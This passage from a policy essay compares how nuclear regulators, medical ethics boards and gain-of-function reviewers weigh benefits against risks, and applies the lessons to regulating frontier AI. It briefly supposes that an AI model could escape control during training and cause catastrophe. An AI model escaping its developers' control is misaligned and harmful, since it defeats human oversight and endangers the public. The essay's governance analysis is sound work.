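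Other critics think the money would do more good elsewhere. *Nuclear power announcement 'is not good news for Wales'* (Shipton, 2025) reports that Nuclear Free Local Authorities, a campaign group, wanted to spend it on home insulation and renewable energy. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government never compares nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. Both criticisms concern the wider policy. The justification test could not have resolved them because it does not require a comparison with alternatives.

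The same gap appeared in July 2026, when the House of Lords debated the regulations that would give the decision legal effect. Lord Roborough asked how the cost of the electricity would compare with other sources, and Baroness Grender asked how the government would stop the project from slowing down renewable energy. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026), the minister replied that this process doesn't determine cost effectiveness, which the government considers separately. Separating these questions is reasonable if someone later compares the project with its alternatives, but otherwise a use can be approved at every stage without ever having to be better than the alternatives.

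The process also gave objectors little opportunity to object. Defra's *Consultation on the Nuclear Industry Association's Application for Regulatory Justification* (2025) asked whether the reactor belonged to a new class, whether that class was suitably defined, and whether the application contained enough information. It didn't ask whether the benefits outweighed the harm, and it excluded wider nuclear policy. The government had expected to consult again on its proposed decision, but didn't because it considered the evidence clear enough.

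The decision-maker was also barely independent of the reactor's promoters. Because the energy department promotes nuclear power, the environment department made the decision. This arrangement satisfies the law. But the government had already granted up to £210 million towards the design, and a state-owned company had chosen it for Britain's first small reactors. The government announced the Welsh site in November 2025, while the consultation was still open. To reject the reactor, the environment secretary would have had to overturn her own government's plans.

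The approval also set no limit on how many of these reactors companies may build. The government found no reason to restrict the number on one site, since several reactors raise the same issues as one, only on a larger scale. Dose limits still apply, and each project needs its own licence and permits. According to *Building our nuclear nation*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the government now wants early justification for all light water reactors, the most common type, which could let a single decision cover many designs.

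### What "more good than harm" means today

ICRP is reconsidering how to apply the principle. In 2022 it set up a group of specialists, Task Group 124, reasoning that decisions about radiation need social and ethical values as well as science. The group's questions, listed in ICRP's *Task Group 124*, include how to compare health, economic and social benefits with the harm from radiation, how to balance individual rights against the common good, and who should make the final decision. The group is also considering how to value the protection of animals and ecosystems.

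The group held an online workshop in May 2023 and a conference session that November. In *Application of the Principle of Justification*, a poster from the November meeting, ICRP announced a draft report on what doing more good than harm "means in society today". As of September 2026, almost fifty years after ICRP made net benefit a requirement, it was still working out how to judge one, and the group's list of progress ended with the 2023 meetings.

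### Applying the principle to AI

Regulators can limit radiation exposure because doses can be measured in a single unit, the sievert. To calculate a dose, physicists measure the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of matter and multiply it by factors for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. As ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* records, the common unit lets regulators add doses from outside the body to doses from radioactive material inside it. The factors involve some judgement, but health data from exposed populations support them.

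Catastrophic AI risk has no such unit, and regulators can't add up the capability levels that companies use instead. The contrast is weaker for rare disasters, because nuclear regulators must also estimate the probability of a major accident. But the Rolls-Royce design uses the world's most common type of reactor, which has thousands of reactor-years of operating experience. AI regulators have no comparable record for a new model with new abilities.

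A limit on individual risk, which is meant to protect the few most exposed people, would be far too loose for a risk that everyone shares. The public dose limit for radiation corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, but few people come close to it. In Britain, all artificial sources other than medicine contribute less than 0.3% of the average dose, and that contribution is less than a hundredth of the limit. Everyone would face the same risk from an AI catastrophe that killed all humans. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 would meet the individual limit, but the expected toll would be about 400,000 deaths a year.

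Classes would also be harder to define. A smoke detector has one purpose, but the same AI model can help design drugs, write advertisements and plan cyberattacks. If a regulator approved "large language models" as a class, a far more capable model could enter the market without a new decision. A narrower class might cover one model with a stated level of ability and a stated form of access, such as use by vetted laboratories. Releasing a more capable version, or offering the model as a free download, would then need its own justification.

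Much of the procedure doesn't require a unit of risk. A government could require AI developers to submit an appraisal of benefits and harms to a body that doesn't promote AI. That body would judge the appraisal, publish its reasons and reopen the decision when new evidence appears. The government could also presume that some uses are unjustified, as radiation regulators do with toys. For example, it might refuse to let a companion chatbot give detailed help with virology, however popular the product was, because that ability is dangerous and contributes almost nothing to the chatbot's purpose. The developer could still sell the chatbot without it.

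## Medical research: risks reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits

Medical ethics boards apply a test much like the one in radiation protection, but to one study at a time. The people at risk have usually agreed to take part, though many can expect little or no benefit themselves.

The American rules followed the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it had become generally available. In 1974 Congress created a commission to set out ethical principles for research on people. The commission wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), which has three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires assessing risks and benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly.

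### Three versions of the rule

The commission doubted that boards could calculate the balance of risks and benefits exactly. It called phrases such as "in a favorable ratio" metaphorical and expected that numerical methods would rarely be available. It still wanted boards to distinguish the probability of each harm from its severity, and to check researchers' estimates against known facts. Risks and benefits to the subjects normally carry special weight. Benefits to other people can sometimes justify a risk on their own, as long as the researchers protect the subjects' rights.

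The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human research, requires that risks to subjects be reasonable in relation to any benefits they can expect and to the importance of the knowledge the research may produce (section 46.111(a)(2), in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). The rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for doctors and researchers, sets a similar condition. Its 2024 revision allows medical research on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them, and the search for knowledge can never come before their rights and interests. The revision also added that researchers should "carefully consider how the benefits, risks and burdens of research are distributed", according to the American Medical Association's *Office of International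 Relations* page.

None of these texts requires a board to rank studies. A board can approve a mediocre study on the same day as a brilliant one, because the two don't compete for a limited amount of risk.

### Minimising first, weighing second

A board starts by removing unnecessary risk. Suppose a study of a lung drug plans three biopsies per volunteer, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury. If one biopsy would answer the question equally well, the researchers have to drop the other two, even if the board thinks the knowledge is worth a total risk of 3 in 10,000. If the volunteers' doctors already need a biopsy for diagnosis, the researchers can use the same tissue and add no biopsy risk.

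If a review board weighed a study's risks against its benefits without first checking whether the risks could be reduced, it would approve a study with unnecessary risks as long as the benefits were greater. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by approving a valuable model without asking whether the developer could deliver the same benefits with tighter access or better safeguards.

The board then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits to subjects and the value of the knowledge. It counts only the risks and benefits that the research adds. If patients would receive chemotherapy anyway, the board excludes both its side effects and its benefits.

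A study must be approved by a majority of the board members at a meeting, and at least one member present must be concerned mainly with non-scientific matters. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend them. Officials at the university or hospital can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected.

Boards have a lot of freedom in how they weigh risks against benefits, and they depend heavily on the applicant's evidence. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 148 chairs and co-chairs of American boards. About 73% said their board relied to a great extent on the brochure supplied by the trial's sponsor, while only 8% said the same of experts from outside the board. Although 91% thought their board did an excellent or very good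 job, 38% didn't consider it "very prepared" to analyse the risks to participants. Most of that 38% probably thought their board fairly well prepared, since the average score for preparedness was 13.1 out of 15. But the respondents were rating their own boards, and the survey didn't compare the boards' decisions with what happened to the patients.

### Component analysis and the net risks test

*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes step by step two competing methods for weighing risks against benefits more systematically.

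Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis divides a study into procedures that might directly benefit the participants and procedures that only collect data. A potentially beneficial treatment must meet the standard of competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given its likely benefits to the patient. Expert practitioners must also honestly disagree about which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. For a procedure that only collects data, the review board checks that researchers have minimised the risk and that the knowledge gained justifies the remaining risk. If the participants are vulnerable, such as children, that risk can be at most slightly above minimal. Every component has to pass separately, so a promising cancer drug can't justify a dangerous scan that the trial doesn't need.

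David Wendler and Franklin Miller's net risks test applies the same standard to every procedure. The board first minimises the risks, then asks whether each procedure's potential benefit to the participant compensates for its risks. If it doesn't, the shortfall is a net risk, which must be low and justified by the study's value to society. Finally, the board checks that the net risks of all the procedures together aren't excessive.

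The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose researchers want to compare a new hay fever drug with a placebo for two weeks, although an effective drug already exists. A review board using component analysis would reject the trial, because no expert thinks a placebo is as good as the existing drug. Under the net risks test, the board could accept a net risk of two weeks of sneezing in exchange for a useful result.

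Wendler and Franklin Miller object that the line between the two kinds of procedure is unclear, since one scan can both guide a patient's treatment and supply research data, and that drawing it could block valuable research. Weijer and Paul Miller reply that the net risks test doesn't protect participants adequately or explain how a doctor, who owes each patient good care, can offer them a place in a trial. Much of the dispute is about whether a researcher has a doctor's obligations. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (2026) compares Weijer's approach with one from Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, which requires that participants avoid excessive risk and understand that they have volunteered for an experiment, not personal care.

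Bernabe and colleagues criticise both methods for mixing up separate tasks. They would have the sponsor gather the facts about risks and benefits. The board would then assign a weight to each risk and benefit, consider ways to reduce the risk, and make the decision. Explicit weights would at least show board members where they disagree, but the first estimates would still come from the sponsor, which wants approval.

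Neither method gives boards a way to measure how much social value justifies a given level of risk. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (2006) left it to future research to work out how to estimate the size of a net risk. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* (2026) finds that there is still no accepted method for deciding when a study's social value is proportionate to its risks.

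Both methods could still help an AI regulator. Component analysis would stop a developer from using a model's value as a tutor to justify the model's ability to design viruses, if the developer could remove that ability without harming the tutoring. The last step of the net risks test resembles a risk budget, though it covers only one study.

### Why payment doesn't offset risk

Volunteers often receive money, and many wouldn't take part without it. American regulators nevertheless tell review boards to leave payment out when they weigh a study's risks against its benefits. The FDA's guidance *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018) classes payment as a recruitment incentive, not a benefit. HHS took a similar position in 2013 but added that volunteers may consider the money when deciding whether to take part.

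London, Borasky and Bhan (2012), in *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion*, explain what would go wrong if review boards counted payment as a benefit. Suppose a study would produce no useful knowledge, and volunteers would accept its risks for $3,000. A sponsor who paid them $5,000 could claim that everyone benefited. Sponsors could get almost any risk approved by paying enough, and boards would lose their only means of stopping worthless research.

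Excluding money from a study's benefits is harder to defend when the money is itself the treatment, as in a study of whether cash helps poor families keep their children in school. London and colleagues would cautiously count it as a benefit there. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* (2022) reports that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer rejected the general exclusion, and it cites many studies showing that participants treat money as a benefit.

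For AI, the exclusion would mean that a company couldn't make a dangerous and nearly useless product acceptable by sharing its profits with the public. Compensation might make the distribution fairer, but the product itself would still have to be worth the risk.

### Infecting volunteers with COVID-19

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy people. The participants get no medical benefit, so only the value of the knowledge can justify the risk. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020) proposed such trials to test COVID-19 vaccines faster. The volunteers would be healthy adults aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading. Their risk of dying from an infection would be low, and many would probably have caught the virus anyway, which reduces the risk that the trial adds.

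Britain ran the first Covid-19 human challenge trial. Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London, who led the trial, writes in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (2026) that the government's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned it from a consortium. The first volunteers received the virus as nose drops at London's Royal Free Hospital in March 2021, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022).

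The researchers recruited 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who had never had COVID-19 or been vaccinated against it. They used blood tests, heart scans and chest X-rays to screen out anyone with known risk factors, and gave the rest the lowest dose of the virus they could measure. As a precaution, they assigned six of the first volunteers the antiviral drug remdesivir. All the volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days and could leave only after two consecutive days of clear swabs, which also protected people outside. The researchers followed them for a year, as *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (2024) describes.

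Two volunteers had already developed antibodies before the researchers exposed them to the virus, leaving 34 for analysis. Of these, 18 developed a sustained infection. Most had mild symptoms and none became seriously ill, according to *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2026).

A rough calculation strongly favours the early proposals. Suppose 1 in 10,000 infections at this age is fatal and a trial infects 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01. If getting a vaccine one day sooner would save 5,000 lives, the trial would be expected to save more lives than it took as long as its chance of gaining that day was above 1 in 500,000.

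Critics doubted that the trials had any realistic chance of speeding up the licensing of vaccines. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* considers this the most compelling objection. Logistical problems made faster licensing very unlikely, so the expected benefit didn't justify even a low risk to volunteers. Calculating that benefit can't settle the matter, because nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 500,000 from one of 1 in 50 million. When the possible benefit is this large, a supporter can justify almost any trial by assuming a tiny probability of success. An AI company that expects its model to cure cancer can justify the model's risks in the same way.

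The benefit also changed before the trial began. By March 2021 Britain had authorised three vaccines, so the trial could no longer speed up the first one. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (2025) describes other aims, such as learning how an infection develops and preparing to test vaccines that prevent transmission. The trial did add to knowledge of how infection develops. In some volunteers, researchers detected the virus briefly, but no lasting infection or antibodies followed. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* (2024) tracked the immune responses of 16 participants from the day before exposure, which is almost impossible with natural infections. These scientific gains are much smaller than the benefit of an earlier vaccine.

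Later vaccines were harder to test. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, exposed volunteers who already had antibodies and had difficulty infecting them, even with much higher doses. Most adults had some immunity by then, so the original method had become less useful.

The risks also looked slightly different afterwards. *Changes in memory and cognition* reported that infected volunteers did a little worse than uninfected ones on tests of memory and reasoning for up to a year, although none noticed lasting problems. The groups were small and the practical importance is unclear. *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'* (Chiu and Hampshire, 2025) answered ethical criticism by pointing out that the investigators had followed the World Health Organization's framework, published their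 assessment of risks and benefits in advance and consulted the public. This is a good defence of the procedure, but it doesn't establish how much the knowledge was worth.

### Risks to people outside the study

The Common Rule protects human subjects, defined as living people about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples. The definition doesn't cover a subject's family, neighbours or fellow citizens. Researchers must report unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others", so a review board may learn of danger to bystanders once a study is under way, but the criteria for approval mention only subjects.

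Under the rule, boards also should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among the risks they consider. Without this limit, a board could block a study of drug laws because its members disliked the policy the results might support.

The limit has a serious consequence for AI. Suppose researchers ask 40 volunteers to plan the production of a virus, half of them with help from an AI model, and intend to publish the most effective prompts. The board would consider the volunteers' privacy and discomfort. It would not count the chance that a terrorist uses the prompts. Yet it would count the importance of the knowledge, which depends largely on how people will use it later. The future uses therefore enter the comparison as benefits, while future misuse stays out of the risks. (Governments review some dangerous pathogen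 experiments separately.)

The Belmont Report says that the public should recognise the longer-term risks as well as the benefits of new knowledge for society at large, but it declines to make policy on social experiments and leaves that to a successor commission.

Risk to bystanders became a practical problem in 2017, when a panel considered a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Volunteers could pass the virus to sexual partners, and the virus can cause severe birth defects. The panel decided that such a trial wasn't justified at that time. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who had served on the panel, argued that existing rules deal poorly with risks to bystanders. They proposed a new form of review to address these risks in advance.

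Later work on challenge trials counts risks to third parties as well as participants. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* (2023) compares these combined risks with the benefits to society, which it estimates from the burden of the disease and the probability that the trial helps to reduce it. Under this approach, a favourable ratio is necessary but not sufficient to justify a trial. The method suits tuberculosis because researchers know roughly how many people the disease kills and can trace how an infection might spread from a volunteer.

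Bernstein and colleagues' *Ethics and society review* (2021) describes a process Stanford University built to review the wider effects of AI research. Applicants for certain grants must write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields comments and can ask for changes. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete the process.

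In its first year, the panel worked with a large AI grant programme and reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered the evaluation were willing to go through the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the changes prevented any harm.

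Making the grant conditional gives the panel influence before the work starts, when plans are easy to change. A company that pays for its own research faces no such condition, although governments that supply computing power or buy AI systems could impose a similar one. The Stanford panel also asks researchers to reduce risks but doesn't estimate their probability, so a regulator couldn't use its reviews to determine how much of a risk budget a project would use.

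### Frontier AI as an experiment on the public

Some critics go further and treat the development of advanced AI as research on everyone it endangers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has called it an unethical experiment on billions of people who haven't consented and couldn't give informed consent, because even the developers can't explain or predict what their systems will do.

Under current American law, releasing a product mostly doesn't count as research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rule also doesn't cover a private company's work unless a federal agency funds or regulates it. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the experiment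 because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The published paper treated users' acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent.

A law could extend independent review to frontier AI. If it copied the Common Rule's procedure, a developer would need a review board's approval before training or releasing a model, its chief executive couldn't overrule a rejection, and the board could suspend the work later. Training needs review too because a model could escape control before release. The board would need its own technical staff and access to confidential evidence, or it would depend on the developer's account as medical boards depend on the sponsor's brochure. If each company had a separate board, no board would see the total risk, so someone would still have to add up the risks they approved.

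Informed consent is much harder to transfer to AI. Under the Common Rule, researchers must explain the purpose, the foreseeable risks and the alternatives in understandable language. Participation must be voluntary, and subjects may leave at any time without penalty. An AI company could meet these conditions for a user who accepts a risk of bad medical advice, but that user can't accept a risk of a pandemic on behalf of other people.

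To get consent for a risk of global catastrophe, the company would have to ask about eight billion people. Even if 99.9999% agreed, 8,000 would refuse, and the company couldn't exclude them from the risk. Young children and people who haven't been born yet can't consent. Nobody could withdraw after the release of a model that anyone can download. Requiring universal consent would let any person on Earth veto a model, even one that would save millions of lives. Ethical theories disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to impose a small risk without consent.

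The exceptions to informed consent in medical ethics are a poor fit for catastrophic AI risk. A review board can waive consent when a study would otherwise be impracticable and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. Like the radiation dose limit, this standard is applied to each person's risk separately, so a board could waive consent for a small risk of killing everyone.

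Collective approval is a more realistic substitute. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for introducing experimental technologies. Instead of everyone's individual consent, they require that the people affected be informed and have a say in how the experiment proceeds, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. Other conditions include containing the risks, scaling up gradually and sharing the dangers and benefits fairly. The conditions also require that people be able to withdraw, which would still be impossible in a global catastrophe.

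A vote also leaves open whose approval counts. In 2016, voters in Monroe County, Florida, supported a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes, but voters in Key Haven, the suburb proposed as the release site, opposed it. The problem is larger with frontier AI because the country that approves a model may receive much of the benefit, while people in other countries share the risk and have no vote.

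## Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Virologists sometimes alter a virus so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects a new species, to find out whether a natural virus could change in the same way. People often call this gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments. If an altered virus escaped and started a pandemic, almost all the victims would be people who had no say in the experiment, whereas a medical trial mainly endangers volunteers.

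The dispute over this research began in September 2011. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier called the new virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result with a different experiment. The US government had funded the work, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

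The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended against publishing the two papers as written. Influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments. The authors then revised the papers and supplied more data. NSABB (2012) reviewed the new versions in March 2012 and dropped its objection, and journals published both papers that year.

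### What the experiments were for

Supporters expected the results to improve surveillance. Health agencies collect influenza viruses from birds and other animals, and knowing which genetic changes let a virus spread between mammals could help them pick out the dangerous ones. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried changes that the ferret experiments had identified. Governments could also start making a vaccine before a threatening strain began to spread among people. The experiments also answered a scientific question. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could ever become contagious among mammals, and the only way to prove that it could was to make such a virus.

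The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby doubted that these results did much for public health. Nobody had identified an influenza strain as a threat before it caused a pandemic, so there was no evidence that the new knowledge improved predictions. The effect of a genetic change also depends on the rest of the virus. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked one change that experts treated as a warning sign, so surveillance based on that change might have directed attention elsewhere. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results changed anyone's preparations.

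### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used records of laboratory accidents to estimate the risk of a pandemic. American laboratories had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They used models to put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year.

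Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an altered virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics did, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. They put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million, and only the larger figure fits an expected toll of 2,000. Using a second set of accident data, from a US government institute, they estimated between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year. They offered these figures as an illustration and listed reasons why the true risk could be higher or lower.

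Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American accident reports. He concluded that in his own laboratory, which ten people had access to, a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The upper end of his estimate is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of the other estimate. The gap comes from seven adjustments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed most of them.

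| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (there were none) and only ten workers | 14 | A record of no infections doesn't rule out a substantial rate |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
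| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record partly includes this too, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the stated purpose of the experiments |

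The first reply follows from a standard statistical rule. If an event doesn't occur in N years of observation, its true yearly rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is about 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

Fouchier made these adjustments partly because his laboratory was much better equipped than an ordinary level 3 laboratory. He also argued that quarantine would limit an infected worker to at most one contact, compared with about 100 over five days in normal life. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions worked, and said he had assumed a factor of 10 for the cabinets and training. He added that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections among laboratory staff.

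Multiplying the factors together is the weak step, because one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents in which staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless or not knowing that it contained a deadly strain of bird flu. Workers elsewhere would have had no reason to take precautions. Suppose one infection in 20 happened this way. Quarantine, vaccines and drugs would do nothing to stop it from spreading, so they couldn't reduce the average chance of spread by more than a factor of 20, however well they worked in the other 19 cases. Replacing Fouchier's two factors of 100 with a single factor of 20 shortens the interval from 33 billion years to about 66 million. The earlier precautions could fail in the same way, which would shorten it further.

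The total risk also depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, their combined chance of starting a pandemic would be 0.14% to 1.4% a year, or roughly 1.4% to 13% over a decade. No authority limits this total. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that governments generally learn of such experiments in other countries when a journal publishes the results.

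Even the critics' figures don't settle whether the research is worthwhile. Fouchier observes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a rate of roughly 3.3% a year. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, a year of work at one laboratory would offset the deaths it was expected to cause by preventing between 0.3% and 3% of one year's expected deaths from natural pandemics. If the knowledge stayed useful for decades, it could prevent that many deaths with a much smaller effect each year. Critics therefore need to show that the benefits are small or that safer research could provide them.

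### When a lower risk means a lower benefit

Fouchier's last adjustment also affects the benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that if viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, experiments on them can't reliably predict human pandemics. Suppose only a quarter of the viruses made in ferret experiments would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but three quarters of the viruses that health officials identified as threats from the results would be harmless.

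If the benefit also fell to a quarter, the benefit-to-risk ratio wouldn't change. Lipsitch and Inglesby think the benefit could fall further, or become negative, because false alarms divert effort from real threats. Fouchier answers that scientists can still learn from ferrets how viruses spread through the air, just as they learn about the immune system from mice, as long as they check the results before applying them to people. His argument supports the experiments as basic science, but it weakens the claim that they give early warning of a pandemic.

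### The American attempt to weigh both sides

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, found that this might affect 18 of more than 250 projects on these viruses. Officials later allowed a few of the 18 to resume.

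NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits of these experiments. The firm produced 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met, so Klotz's *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) discusses only the chapter on accidents.

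*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises how Gryphon compared altered viruses with natural ones, and the altered viruses' benefits with those of other research. For accidents, the firm modelled how a worker might become infected, whether the infection would escape local control and how many people might die worldwide. Only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic.

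Most of the altered viruses that Gryphon considered would pose less total risk than the natural strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. The exception was a virus that was as contagious as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. This comparison helps identify the most worrying experiments, but it can't establish that work on the 1918 strain is worth the risk.

According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's figures implied a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic, or one such pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. Fouchier's estimate isn't directly comparable because it covered a single, unusually secure laboratory. But Gryphon was an outside assessor that modelled the accidents in detail, and its estimate was far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's.

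Gryphon couldn't convert the ferret results into a rate of spread among people, a conversion Casagrande calls impossible. It could only partly quantify the risk of deliberate misuse, because nobody can predict how often someone will try to steal a virus. It did calculate that if someone stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public with it once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. Gryphon therefore recommended giving security as much attention as safety.

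The benefits were even harder to measure. Gryphon's staff reviewed the published arguments on both sides, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed researchers and vaccine developers. They judged whether each kind of experiment offered a benefit that other methods could not. For example, they found some coronavirus experiments critical for developing animals that get sick the way people do, which scientists need for testing treatments. Alternative methods were available for several other purposes. But the staff didn't express the benefits and risks in a common unit, so the study produced no benefit-to-risk ratio.

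The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016) concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra review: work that could produce a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen likely to spread widely among people. It advised funders to support such work only if the potential benefits justified the risks and no equally effective, less risky method could answer the same scientific question. The board didn't set a numerical limit on the risk.

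### Is there a safer way?

That last condition draws on medical ethics. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for research on people, written after the trials of Nazi doctors. They read it as allowing an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method can provide them. They apply this standard to everyone a pandemic could reach, not only to study subjects.

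The requirement changes what a regulator has to calculate. Suppose a year of ferret experiments would save an expected 1,000 lives and cost an expected 400, a ratio of 2.5. They pass an ordinary test of benefit against risk. But suppose the same money spent on vaccine research that creates no new virus would save 900 lives and cost one. Choosing the ferret experiments would then save an extra 100 lives at a cost of 399. In general, if the dangerous project has benefit B₁ and risk R₁ and the safer one has B₂ and R₂, the regulator should look at

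(B₁ − B₂)/(R₁ − R₂).

Here that is about 0.25, so the experiments do more harm than good compared with the alternative. Lipsitch and Inglesby recommend this approach, in which a funder compares everything it could do about influenza if it included the dangerous experiments to everything it could do if it left them out. Radiation regulators, by contrast, don't reject a practice just because an alternative exists.

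NSABB's wording is less strict than this calculation. Under that wording, the vaccine research wouldn't rule out the experiments, because it saves 900 lives rather than 1,000 and so isn't "equally effective". The alternative must also answer the same scientific question, so researchers can decide the outcome by how they phrase the question. Only the dangerous experiment can answer whether H5N1 can become contagious in mammals, but if the question is how to reduce deaths from influenza, there are many alternatives, including better surveillance and vaccines that work against many strains.

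The same reasoning shows a flaw in simply ranking AI uses by benefit per unit of risk, which credits each use with its whole benefit even if a safer use could supply most of it. If a narrow model that predicts protein shapes gives drug developers most of what they need, a regulator assessing a general model with expert knowledge of viruses should count only the additional drugs it would make possible. That could move the general model from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

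### From case-by-case review to a ban

In January 2017 the White House issued guidance based on the board's advice. That December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework that included the condition about safer alternatives, and NIH lifted the funding pause. A panel from across the department would review the most dangerous proposals, but only if the funding agency referred them.

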